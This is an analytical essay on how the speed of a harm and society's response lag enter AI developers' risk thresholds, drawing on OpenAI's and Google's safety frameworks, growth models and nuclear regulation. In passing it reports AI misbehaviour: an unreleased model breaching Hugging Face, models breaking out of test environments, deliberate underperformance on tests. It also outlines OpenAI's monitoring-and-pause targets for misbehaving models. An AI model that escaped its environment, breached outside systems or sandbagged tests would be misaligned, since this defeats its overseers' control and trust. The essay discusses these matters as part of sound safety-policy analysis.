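# Speed of harm and time for society to adapt as inputs to AI risk thresholds

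## How AI risk thresholds work and where speed enters them

An AI risk threshold is a level of estimated risk above which a developer or regulator requires more safeguards for a model or forbids an action, such as releasing it. Most large AI developers have published thresholds in documents with titles like "frontier safety framework" (a frontier model is one near the limit of what AI can currently do). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these documents. They differ considerably between companies, but they commonly include conditions for halting development, tests that try to reveal everything a model can do, a timetable for those tests, and a procedure for revising the policy. The documents began as voluntary promises, but developers now also use them to show compliance with laws, in particular California's Transparency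 in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act.

Developers set the thresholds mainly by the severity and likelihood of a harm, but some also consider how quickly it would unfold. An attack that shuts down a power grid does much of its damage within hours, while a campaign that erodes public trust in elections might take years, during which journalists, courts and online platforms may notice it and act against it. If they can be relied on to act, a developer has some reason to take lighter precautions in advance. This reasoning depends on a slow-harm assumption, namely that the harm unfolds slowly enough for society to respond before it becomes severe. Developers apply this assumption mainly to harmful manipulation, which means using a model to change beliefs or behaviour, by deception or pressure, in ways that lead to serious harm.

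### Severity, likelihood and capability

The standard way to combine severity and likelihood is to multiply them. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 10,000 people has an expected toll of ten deaths a year, the same as a hazard that kills ten people every year. Developers first set a minimum severity and concentrate on harms above it, rather than applying this arithmetic directly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI addresses lesser harms elsewhere in its safety work, and says the high bar helps it give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size.

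Likelihood is harder to estimate because there is no record of AI-assisted epidemics from which to work out a rate. Developers therefore mostly use a capability threshold, a level of model ability that stands in for a level of risk. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), for example, Google identifies the main routes by which a model could lead to severe harm. For each route, it works out the minimum a model would have to be able to do, which it calls a Critical Capability Level, and then tests whether models are getting close to it. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), a model reaches the critical level when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

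OpenAI defines two risk levels in each area. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing means, for example by enabling someone with only basic technical training to make a known biological or chemical threat. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new means of causing severe harm that has no ready precedent.

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer must apply deployment and security safeguards. Deployment safeguards, such as refusal training, monitoring, identity checks and account closures, limit what users can get out of a released model. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A thief who copies the weights can remove the refusal training and run the model where the developer can't monitor it. Once the safeguards are ready, the developer estimates the remaining risk and decides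 whether to accept it. Google and OpenAI also consider what other companies' models can already do, since one more release adds little danger if an equally capable and less guarded model is public.

A threshold can stop work that is under way. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model then in development, might have critical cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and put its largest planned training run on hold. This was less strict than the Preparedness Framework, which calls for a halt to further development at this level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Smaller training runs continued, as did the Astra work that met a new security standard. Another cause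 of the slowdown was an earlier breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by a different unreleased OpenAI model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Some of the timing provisions in these documents address the pace of AI development rather than the speed of harm. Google, for instance, sets an alert threshold a little below each critical level because a fast-improving series of models might cross that level between full assessments. Whether a capability arrives suddenly or over several generations of models, it can do its damage slowly or within an afternoon.

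### The parts of a response

Society has time to respond to a harm if the response lag is shorter than the time the harm takes to become severe. The response lag is the time from the start of the harm to effective control, and it has three parts. Detection lasts until somebody with the means to act knows that the harm is happening and roughly what is causing it. Decision lasts until they have chosen a measure. Deployment, here meaning putting the remedy in place rather than releasing a model, lasts until the measure works at the scale of the harm.

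OpenAI has put figures on part of this sequence for one kind of incident, a model that misbehaves inside the company's own research systems. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more elaborate AI systems for investigation. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within a further 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The remedy takes almost no time to deploy because it only requires stopping a job on OpenAI's own computers. The target is therefore about an hour in total, not counting any time before the detectors notice the behaviour. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing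 power that it uses to run the monitored models.

An influence campaign is a much less convenient thing to respond to. Its operators hide, and each of their messages may look like an ordinary opinion. The effect, if it shows at all, shows in surveys or votes that have many other causes. A developer who does notice can close the accounts within minutes. The beliefs that the campaign has already changed are then a matter for platforms, broadcasters, electoral authorities and perhaps a parliament, none of which works to a 30-minute target. So a slow harm may well meet a slow response. If a harm takes five years to become severe, and people need four years to recognise it and two more to agree on a law, the slowness has bought nothing. (How much damage builds up in the meantime depends on how the harm grows.)

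Whose response time matters also depends on who controls the model. A developer can change or withdraw a hosted model, which users reach only through the developer's servers. It can't do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, or with stolen weights, so only society can respond. If a harm is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo it at acceptable cost, either response does little after the fact.

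### Speed as a test of which risks to track

Speed matters most at the start, when a developer chooses which risks get thresholds. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 includes an early test for this choice. An outcome had to be plausible, catastrophic, "net new" (out of reach without frontier AI) and "instantaneous or irremediable". Two months later, OpenAI reused the last phrase in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework and acknowledged in a footnote that Meta's document had partly informed its criteria. OpenAI replaced "catastrophic" with "severe" and added a fifth requirement, that evaluators can measure the capability behind the harm.

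An outcome meets OpenAI's speed criterion if, "once realized", it does severe harm straight away, or if severe harm is bound to follow because nobody has a "feasible" way to remedy it. Because either condition is enough, the criterion excludes only outcomes whose harms are both gradual and remediable. A slow harm with no feasible remedy would therefore stay on OpenAI's list if it also met the other four criteria.

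OpenAI itself relies on the second half of the test. It says it added AI self-improvement, the ability of a system to speed up AI research, partly because the risk is "potentially irremediable". This is the only area in which a rate defines the threshold. A model counts as Critical if it brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that such progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's concern is that new risks would then emerge faster than its oversight could identify and mitigate them. OpenAI is therefore comparing a speed with a response lag, although it does not use that term.

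Two phrases in the criterion, "once realized" and "feasible", are open to interpretation. A manipulation campaign may run for a year before an election and decide the result on a single day. The harm is slow if measured from the start of the campaign, but instantaneous if the election result is taken as the outcome. Similarly, a feasible remedy may arrive too late because detection took too long or the people with authority to apply it could not agree. OpenAI does not specify how quickly a remedy must work to count as feasible.

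Regulators in Europe have given speed a smaller role. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments by which developers can show compliance with the AI Act. Its Appendix 1.2.2 lists contributing characteristics, which count towards treating a risk as systemic, meaning large enough in reach to affect society as a whole. High velocity and difficulty of reversal are separate items on the list, and neither is required. Signatories must also assess four specified risks in any case: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A company that has signed the Code therefore cannot leave out manipulation on the grounds that it is slow. This approach seems sounder than a pass-or-fail test for speed, since a wrong guess about speed does less damage when speed is one consideration among several.

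Velocity is also narrower than urgency. A risk can be urgent because the harm could start soon, even if it would then take years to unfold, so a ranking by urgency could put manipulation fairly high.

Anthropic left persuasive AI out of the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy because it thought nobody yet understood the capability well enough to make commitments about it. That reason concerns measurement rather than speed, and better experiments could address it.

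### The removal of persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, included persuasion as a tracked category, but version 2 does not. OpenAI devotes one paragraph to the change, most of it about what the company does instead. It prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views, studies the persuasive abilities of its models, investigates influence operations, and supports technical standards and state laws on content provenance (labels that record where a piece of media came from). It writes that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI ends by saying that the framework is for risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

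OpenAI does not say which criterion persuasion fails. The footnote to that last sentence defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the criterion is probably severity. But "criteria" is plural, and the appeal to society-wide solutions sounds more like a claim that remedies exist than a claim about severity.

The five criteria give no clear answer for persuasion. A causal path is easy to describe, such as incitement that leads to mass violence or a rumour that causes bank runs. Propaganda has preceded mass killing, which is evidence that the harm can be severe but also that it is not net new. Measurement is difficult because an experiment can show that a model changes people's opinions in conversation without coming close to showing that it could cause harm on the scale of OpenAI's definition. Whether persuasion meets the fifth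 criterion depends on how long changed beliefs last and whether anyone can change them back.

Persuasion is also missing from OpenAI's Research Categories, a list of capabilities that do not meet all five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. Nuclear and radiological threats moved there in version 2, along with capabilities such as deliberately underperforming on tests. Listing persuasion there would have committed OpenAI to developing threat models and evaluations for it, and to sharing summaries of the findings where feasible. The fifth criterion did not require OpenAI to leave persuasion off this list.

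There is still a reasonable case for the decision. A framework with a high threshold is effective only if the company applies that threshold consistently, and a persuasive model has no route to thousands of deaths as direct as a biological weapon's. Much of the danger of a persuasion campaign also comes from outside the model, from the accounts, the audience and the political situation, so a laboratory test before release may reveal little about the eventual harm. Misuse of this kind also tends to grow in public view. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary otherwise critical of version 2, notes that a developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers and would probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse. On that view, the company would have a warning and a remedy, which it would not have if a pathogen were already spreading.

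The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the word "irremediable" because people who have already been persuaded may not want the persuasion reversed (*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, 2025). The victims of most harms are the first to call for a remedy, but successful manipulation leaves people content with their new beliefs and suspicious of anyone who offers to correct them. Manipulation also directly interferes with the detection and decision stages of response lag, because both depend on the judgement of people the campaign has reached.

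The strength of this objection depends on who is persuaded. If a campaign wins over a tenth of an electorate, the other nine tenths can still notice and respond, and many of them will have a strong interest in doing so. That ability to respond is lost if the campaign wins over a majority, or the few officials who would have to order the countermeasure. In either case, the campaign's duration matters less than whether enough people with authority remain unpersuaded. OpenAI's criterion could cover this, since a harm that nobody in power wants to remedy has no feasible remedy in practice, but the company has not published an analysis of this point.

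The case for the decision also has a weakness, because withdrawal and early warning apply only to hosted models, and nobody can recall an open-weight one. The societal measures OpenAI mentions cover only part of the problem. A provenance label helps a viewer who wonders whether a video is genuine, but it does little for someone in a long private conversation who knows they are talking to an AI and finds its arguments convincing.

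Mowshowitz also criticizes version 2 for dropping two of version 1's four levels, which ran from Low to Critical. OpenAI said it removed Low and Medium because they played no part in its operations. Mowshowitz replies that they helped people think about how capable a model was, as marks on a continuous scale. His complaint is about the framework in general, but such marks would be particularly useful for tracking gradual harms. Now that the framework no longer covers persuasion, it also doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing regular ratings that would let outsiders watch that capability grow.

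### Speed as a reason for cheaper security

Google's framework still covers harmful manipulation and gives it its own critical level. A model reaches that level when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" over the course of its interactions in high-stakes settings, enough to reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change considerably.

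Google considers speed when it recommends how well a company should guard the weights of such a model. The recommendations use a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, on which higher levels are meant to stop more capable thieves. Google added "Level 2+", which builds on RAND's second level with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

| Critical level | Recommended security | Google's reasons, in brief |
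|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 2+ | Defences against some of these threats are hard to build, but the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be very capable thieves |
| Cyber | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model, but automated defence and "social adaptation" mean that higher security is probably not worth its cost to innovation |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | The "lower velocity" of the harm and the viability of "social defenses" count against costly security |
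| Acceleration of AI research | 3 | Theft could weaken society's ability to adapt to powerful AI and govern it, with long-lasting consequences |
| Full automation of AI research | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could reach much stronger capabilities in a short time |

The argument from velocity applies only to the theft of model weights, not to the safeguards for a released model. For those safeguards, Google prescribes the same process for all misuse risks: build the safeguards, test them, judge the remaining risk, and release the model only if that risk is acceptable. The factors Google suggests for this judgement include the effectiveness of the safeguards, the likelihood and consequences of misuse, the scale of the release and the record of similar events, but not the speed of the harm. Google's text therefore does not support reading "lower velocity" as a reason to treat manipulation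 more leniently in general.

The argument from slowness also hasn't led to weaker security for manipulation than for the other misuse risks. All three are at 2+, and version 3.1 raised them to that level together. At most, slowness helped keep manipulation from going higher, and even this is doubtful, because cyber attacks, which can be very fast, are at the same level on much the same grounds. Google's main premise for both risks appears to be that society can defend itself, with speed as a supporting reason only for manipulation.

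That premise is hard to apply to stolen weights. Once a model's weights are stolen, its developer cannot monitor the thief's use, close accounts or withdraw the model, so the response falls entirely to society. Google does not specify which social defences it has in mind or how long they would take to work. Without some estimate of that time, "lower velocity" can only mean slower than other harms.

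In the bottom two rows of the table, Google applies the same reasoning in the opposite direction, recommending stronger security because a theft could leave society less able to adapt or could lead to far more powerful systems in a short time. So the framework already includes the idea that protection should depend on how a harm's pace compares with society's capacity to respond, but it provides no way to measure either.

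### Monitoring in place of testing

Slow harm can also be a reason to act later. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The Preparedness Framework stayed in force, and OpenAI called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document has to cover manipulation because the European Code does, so OpenAI restored persuasion to its published commitments, in a different form, a year after it had removed it.

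OpenAI sets out three tiers of risk, with descriptions and examples, for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but gives harmful manipulation only a paragraph. That paragraph refers to "this risk tier" without setting one out. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and writes that many of the risks "are best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring", rather than through evaluations before release. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, but is still at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation.

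Monitoring real use makes sense, for the reasons already given about laboratory tests of persuasion. But a company that relies on monitoring after release accepts that some harm will occur before it acts, and in effect assumes that it will notice the campaign soon enough. OpenAI describes how it may learn of an incident (automated monitoring, reports from employees or users, a notice from a regulator, a press story) and how staff then classify, investigate and contain it. It sets no time limits for these steps, apart from a promise to meet any legal reporting deadlines, whereas it sets 30-minute targets for models in its own research systems. Some of this difference is reasonable, since a model that breaks out of its test environment leaves clearer traces than a persuasive one. However, OpenAI's approach to persuasion, the slower harm, depends on response times it has not published.

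In the newer document, OpenAI's definition of risk includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". These figures are far below the ones in the Preparedness Framework, which makes it easier for manipulation to qualify, but the single-incident condition makes it harder. A harm that spreads over two years and several million conversations may never count as one incident, however large the total becomes. The definition also covers other foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, so it does not exclude diffuse harm. However, an incident-response team begins its work when an incident occurs, so a slow harm may never prompt it to act.

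These texts are changing. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and Axios reported that a rewrite was under way because models were approaching or reaching critical levels that were only hypothetical when the framework was drafted. The announced changes concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, and they respond to risks that unfold within hours. Neither OpenAI's statement nor the Axios report mentions persuasion or the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion.

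## What simple models say about speed, delay and total harm

How much harm society suffers before it gains control depends on the response lag, L, and on how the harm grows. Simple arithmetic shows when slowness helps.

### Four shapes of harm

A single sudden event, such as an explosion, does all its damage at once, so the damage S is the same whether the authorities respond in an hour or a month. A quick response may still save some of the injured or prevent a second attack.

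Other harms accumulate at a steady rate r, so if control begins after a delay L, the total by then is r × L. A fraud that costs its victims $2 million a month does $12 million of damage if the police take six months to stop it, and $24 million if they take a year.

A harm that spreads from person to person, or that draws in imitators, may grow exponentially. If it starts at H₀ and doubles every D, it reaches H₀ × 2^(L/D) after time L. A fraud that begins with 10 victims and doubles every month has 640 victims after six months and 40,960 after a year.

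The last shape is a harm tied to a fixed date, such as an election. A response prevents most of the harm if it takes effect before the vote and none if it takes effect afterwards. A response that takes 60 days is adequate for an operation that begins in January and aims at a November election, but useless for one that begins in October. The people running the operation choose when to start, so they can wait until there is too little time left to respond.

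| Shape | Harm when control begins | Effect of halving the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden event | S | None |
| Steady accumulation | r × L | Halves the harm |
| Exponential growth | H₀ × 2^(L/D) | Reduces the growth factor to its square root |
| Fixed date | 0 if L is shorter than T, otherwise S | Prevents everything or nothing |

Real harms can combine these shapes. A false story may spread exponentially for weeks and then do most of its damage on polling day.

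### The ratio of lag to doubling time

Under exponential growth, the growth factor depends only on L/D, the number of doublings that fit into the response lag. Suppose a harm doubles every 3 days and society needs 21 days to control it. That is 7 doublings, so the harm grows 2⁷ = 128-fold. Another harm doubles only every 90 days, but society needs 1,080 days (about three years) to control it. That is 12 doublings, so the harm grows 2¹² = 4,096-fold, which is 32 times the growth factor of the faster harm.

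Slowness would be a great advantage if the lag stayed the same, because the slow harm grows by only 18% in 21 days. It loses this advantage once its lag passes 630 days, when it has doubled 7 times, as the fast harm does in 21 days. Anyone who describes a harm as slow therefore also has to say how long the response will take. The starting size matters too. If the fast harm begins with 100 victims and the slow one with a single victim, the totals are 12,800 for the fast harm and 4,096 for the slow one.

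Small errors in the estimates have large effects. If the slow harm doubles every 60 days instead of every 90, the same lag allows 18 doublings and growth of more than 260,000-fold. If it does double every 90 days but society can respond nine months sooner, growth falls from 4,096-fold to 512-fold.

Control engineering gives a similar ratio. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, asked whether a government could steer an outbreak by adjusting restrictions in response to daily test reports. These reports describe infections from many days earlier, so the government is always responding to old data. Casella calculated that this approach is reliable only if the total delay, including the time for decisions, is less than about a quarter of the doubling time. In the four outbreaks Casella fitted, the delay was about two to three times the doubling time. The calculation covers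 a standard class of controllers, and Casella notes that no theorem extends it to every possible policy. In a different epidemic model, from *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022), control also becomes unstable if the delay is too long relative to the average time that people stay infectious.

Even with a long lag, a government can suppress an outbreak with one measure strong enough to reverse its growth, if it acts early. In Casella's model, reported active cases kept rising after the lockdowns and peaked at 8 times their lockdown level in Italy and 10 times in France. To stay within hospital capacity, a government therefore has to act when cases are at about a tenth of that capacity, well before the danger is obvious to the public.

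### Where growth stops

No harm doubles forever. A rumour runs out of people who haven't heard it, and a fraud runs out of victims with money. The usual formula for this is the logistic curve, which is nearly exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling K:

harm at control = K / (1 + (K/H₀ − 1) × 2^(−L/D))

The two harms above, each starting at 1, come out as follows.

| Ceiling | Doubles every 3 days, 21-day lag | Doubles every 90 days, 1,080-day lag |
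|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 4,096 |
| 10,000 | 126 | 2,906 |
| 1,000 | 114 | 804 |
| 100 | 56 | 98 |

Saturation shrinks the gap between the two harms, and a ceiling of 100 removes most of it. With that ceiling, almost all of the slow harm has happened before the response takes effect, so the response prevents very little.

Saturation also makes extra delay appear to do little harm. *A feedback SIR (fSIR) model highlights advantages and limitations of infection-dependent mitigation* (2020) describes an epidemic in which people reduce their contacts as they hear of more infections. This caution lowers the peak by about 30%. If the news arrives 7 days late, the peak rises by less than 10%, and if it arrives 14 days late, by 25%. At the paper's infection rates, an unchecked outbreak would initially double about every five days, so a 14-day delay would do far more harm if growth stayed exponential.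 The peak changes so little because the epidemic is running out of people to infect. Even so, the 14-day delay cancels more than half the benefit of caution.

A low limit on a harm's total size is a better reason than slow growth for leaving it out of a safety framework. A harm that could never kill more than a few hundred people would not reach the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, however late society responded. But if a harm could spread to a whole electorate or banking system, slow growth only delays the point at which it becomes severe.

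### Adaptation as a race

These formulas treat control as something that arrives all at once. Society more often adapts by degrees, as people learn to recognise a fraud, banks add checks and courts convict a few offenders. Meanwhile the capability reaches more people. Call the number of people or systems it reaches the exposure. If exposure doubles every d days and defences halve the harm per exposure every h days, then after t days:

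harm per day = initial harm per day × 2^(t/d) × 2^(−t/h)

Total harm falls only if h, the time defences take to halve the harm per exposure, is shorter than d, the time exposure takes to double. If exposure doubles every 12 months and defences halve the harm per exposure every 18 months, total harm doubles every three years even though defences keep improving. If defences halve the harm per exposure every 6 months instead, total harm halves every year.

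The slow-harm assumption is precisely the claim that h is shorter than d. This can hold even when the harm is fast in absolute terms. Spam filters could keep up with a threat that doubles every week if they improved fast enough, while a harm that doubles once a decade will keep growing if defences take longer than a decade to halve it. The inequality applies only once defences have begun to improve. Before that, the harm grows at the full rate of exposure, so it could reach a severe peak even if defences eventually bring it down.

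Road deaths are a well-documented example of this race. In most rich countries they rose from 1945 until about 1970 and then fell, in some by 70–80%. Siem Oppe argued in 1991, in *The development of traffic and traffic safety in six developed countries*, that two trends were enough to explain the fall. Traffic growth was levelling off while the risk per kilometre fell by a constant percentage each year, so the drop in risk eventually had to outweigh the growth in traffic. If Oppe is right, waiting would have been enough to bring deaths down, provided that safety kept improving steadily.

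Brüde and Elvik (2015) disagree in *The turning point in the number of traffic fatalities*. They point out that a steady fall in risk doesn't guarantee that deaths will fall. If traffic grows by 6% a year and risk falls by 5%, deaths keep rising indefinitely. (In the terms used here, d is about 12 years and h is about 13½.) They fitted trends to the years before the peak in six countries and projected them forward. For Norway, the old trends implied a peak of 611 deaths in 1985, but the actual peak was 560 in 1970. Norway's risk per kilometre fell by 2.8% a year before 1970 and by 5.2% a year afterwards, which cut the halving time from about 24 years to 13. Traffic grew more than the earlier trend implied, so a slowdown in driving can't explain why the peak was earlier and lower than projected. Denmark fits Oppe's account fairly well, but the data from all six countries together fit a change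 in trend better. Brüde and Elvik conclude that governments shouldn't expect a turning point without policy.

Their evidence shows a change in trend more clearly than the cause of that change. Still, it suggests that h is partly a matter of choice and may stay too long for decades if nobody works to shorten it.

Even in an industry with an excellent safety record, h can be long. MIT News' *Study* reports MIT professor Arnold Barnett's calculation that the risk of death per airline boarding has halved about every ten years since the late 1960s. At that rate, total deaths fall only if boardings take more than ten years to double. The improvement is also uneven. Between 2018 and 2022, countries with the weakest safety records had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as those with the strongest, so a worldwide average for h can hide places where adaptation has hardly begun.

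### The value of waiting

The possibility of learning more is a reason for delay when a harm is irreversible, even if the expected benefits of going ahead exceed the expected harm. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced this idea to environmental economics, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version of it. An owner can develop a piece of land now or later, and nobody can undo the development. The future benefits are uncertain now but will be known by the second period. An owner who builds now has to live with the result, whereas one who waits can choose after learning which use is better. The option value is the difference between choosing after the uncertainty is resolved and choosing now on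 the basis of averages:

option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

Here E is the expected value, and "develop" and "preserve" are the second-period benefits of each choice. The option value is never negative, even if the owner doesn't dislike risk. It depends on learning, so, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains, there is nothing to gain by waiting if waiting can't resolve the uncertainty.

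An invented example applies this to an AI model. Suppose that each year of use brings benefits worth 10, and that there is a 20% chance that the model also does damage worth 40 a year. The expected net benefit is 10 − 8 = 2 a year. The developer is planning for two years and can release the model now or after one year. If a year of study would settle whether the model is harmful, a developer who waits gets nothing in the first year and an expected 8 in the second, because there is an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance that the model is found harmful and not released. The table compares this with immediate release.

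| How the developer learns of the harm | Release now, open weights | Release now, hosted | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a year of study or a year of use | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Only from use | 4 | 10 | 2 |

If a year of study would reveal the harm, waiting is better than releasing open weights, because the developer can't take the weights back. Releasing a hosted model immediately is better than waiting, because the developer can withdraw it after a bad first year. If the harm appears only in use, waiting is the worst choice, because the developer learns nothing during the year.

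Economists who study AI adoption disagree mainly about which row of this table is realistic. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns with time, whether or not it uses the technology, and that some industries can't switch back after a disaster. They find that adoption should start slowly and speed up only once a disaster seems unlikely. They also find that a technology that improves faster should generally be adopted more slowly if the potential damage is large and grows with its capabilities. A disaster would then do more damage, while a short delay would sacrifice little compared with the technology's long-run benefits. This is one argument for counting speed in a threshold, although it concerns how fast the technology improves, not how fast the harm occurs.

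Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only through use, and more reliably as use grows. If adoption is reversible, adopting quickly can then be right even at an expected loss at first. If the chance of harm in the example rises to 30%, a hosted release has an expected loss of 2 in the first year but an expected gain of 7 in the second. If adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that caution is again warranted, and the best policy may be to adopt partially and learn from that.

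Gans's argument is strong for harms that show quickly. It is much weaker for manipulation, because in both economic models a period without visible harm counts as evidence of safety, and one such year is weak evidence about a harm that takes several years to notice. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance that the AI model is harmful. If a year of use would reveal the harm nine times out of ten, a year without visible harm lowers the probability to about 2%. If it would reveal the harm one time in ten, the probability falls only to about 18%. The case for learning by use also assumes that the regulator acts as soon as the harm appears, so any further delay in responding reduces the benefit.

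*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It considers a regulator facing a company that may know more than the regulator and may not bear all the harm it causes. To do best in the worst case, the regulator caps how far the technology can scale up in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. Under the paper's assumptions, this is also the only such policy that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. Slower scaling also gives society time to reduce the harm itself, through new laws, safety research or vaccines. A speed limit therefore lengthens d while society works on shortening h. The result doesn't determine how high the cap should be. That would require estimates of the benefits and harms, which nobody yet has for manipulation.

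Arguments for waiting should distinguish waiting to release a model from waiting to restrict it. The OECD makes a similar point about climate change, where a government that delays may avoid wasted spending but allows irreversible warming. People usually use the assumption that harm will be slow to argue for delaying safeguards until there is evidence of harm. However, a developer can generally loosen a safeguard that proves unnecessary but can't recover published weights. Option value is therefore a reason to start with safeguards, at least for open-weight models, unless the safeguards have large drawbacks.

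### Collingridge's dilemma

The option to act later is worth less if acting later is harder. David Collingridge made this argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Decades later the pollution was obvious, but by then whole economies depended on cars.

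If Collingridge is right, L gets longer as the technology spreads. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, until groups with an interest in its survival obstruct control. This could explain why responses to slow harms are so often slow. If a harm takes five years to become visible, customers, suppliers and investors have five years to come to depend on its source, so the decision stage of the response starts late and takes longer.

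Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to discover and correct. A hosted AI model fits this description better than an open-weight one. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that correctability costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If prediction were impossible, as Collingridge held, there would be no basis for that decision. Croy thinks prediction is usually possible to some degree, and that developers should keep at least some correctable options open.

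That objection weakens the case for a rule that every model must be easy to withdraw. It weakens the dilemma itself less, because AI developers are rarely completely ignorant. They have test results and experience with earlier models, and they can at least compare how long it would take to notice a mistake under different forms of release.

### Whether severity already includes speed

One objection is that severity already accounts for speed. If society can stop a slow harm early, the harm will kill fewer people, and a correct estimate of its severity will be lower. Treating slowness as a further reason for leniency would then count it twice.

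The objection is correct if severity means the harm that remains after society has responded. Suppose society takes 630 days to control the harm that doubles every 90 days. An analyst who estimates its severity at 128 times its starting size has already accounted for both the doubling time and the lag, so a further discount for slowness would be a mistake.

But thresholds often use other measures. A capability threshold depends on test results, which are the same however long society would take to respond. A worst-case estimate corresponds to the ceiling K, so two harms with the same ceiling get the same score even if society would stop one at a hundredth of K and the other only near K. When severity is measured in either of these ways, speed and response lag add information.

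It isn't always clear which measure a developer is using. Google's critical level for manipulation refers to additional expected harm at severe scale. If that expectation already allows for social defences, Google counts them twice when it also cites them as a reason against costlier security. The defences are also easy to overrate. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which argues for much more investment in them, warns that they guarantee nothing and don't entitle developers to make risky releases.

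Speed also affects which safeguards can work, even when the severity estimate is perfect. A 1% chance of a sudden event that kills 10,000 people has an expected toll of 100 deaths, the same as a growing harm that will kill 100 people before society controls it. A monitoring team that halves the response lag does nothing about the sudden event, so the developer has to rely on measures in place before release, such as refusal training and tight control of the weights. If the growing harm doubles every 3 days and the lag falls from 21 days to 10½, the harm grows about 11-fold instead of 128-fold, and the toll falls from 100 deaths to about 9. Monitoring after release would be a sensible choice for the growing harm, at least for a hosted model.

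## Safety rules in other industries that count warning time

Several older industries already build response time into their safety requirements. US nuclear regulators set a stricter limit for radioactive releases that happen before people can evacuate than for reactor accidents in general. Carmakers have to build a system to a higher standard if a driver couldn't recover from its failure. Dam owners estimate flood deaths partly from how much warning people downstream would get. All three industries compare the speed of a harm with people's ability to respond, and the ratio of lag to doubling time makes a similar comparison for a growing harm.

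### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges reactors partly by two frequencies. Core damage frequency is the expected rate of accidents that severely damage the nuclear fuel. A frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year means one such accident is expected in 10,000 years of operation. These accidents don't necessarily harm anyone outside the plant, because a strong sealed structure called the containment surrounds the reactor. Large early release frequency covers only the accidents in which a lot of radioactive material escapes the containment quickly.

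NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, counts a release as "early" if it comes before the "effective implementation of offsite emergency response and protective actions", so that it could cause health effects soon afterwards. The definition sets no number of hours. A release eight hours into an accident would be early near a city that takes ten hours to evacuate, but not at a remote site that takes three. Under the federal rules that CustomsMobile reproduces, a plant's emergency plan must describe who authorises an evacuation, how the public learns of it and how it would proceed.

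The guide applies when an operator wants to change a plant's licensed design or procedures in a way that could affect risk. The figures in this table are per reactor per year.

| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | NRC's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers the change without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers the change only if the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴ for core damage or 10⁻⁵ for early releases |
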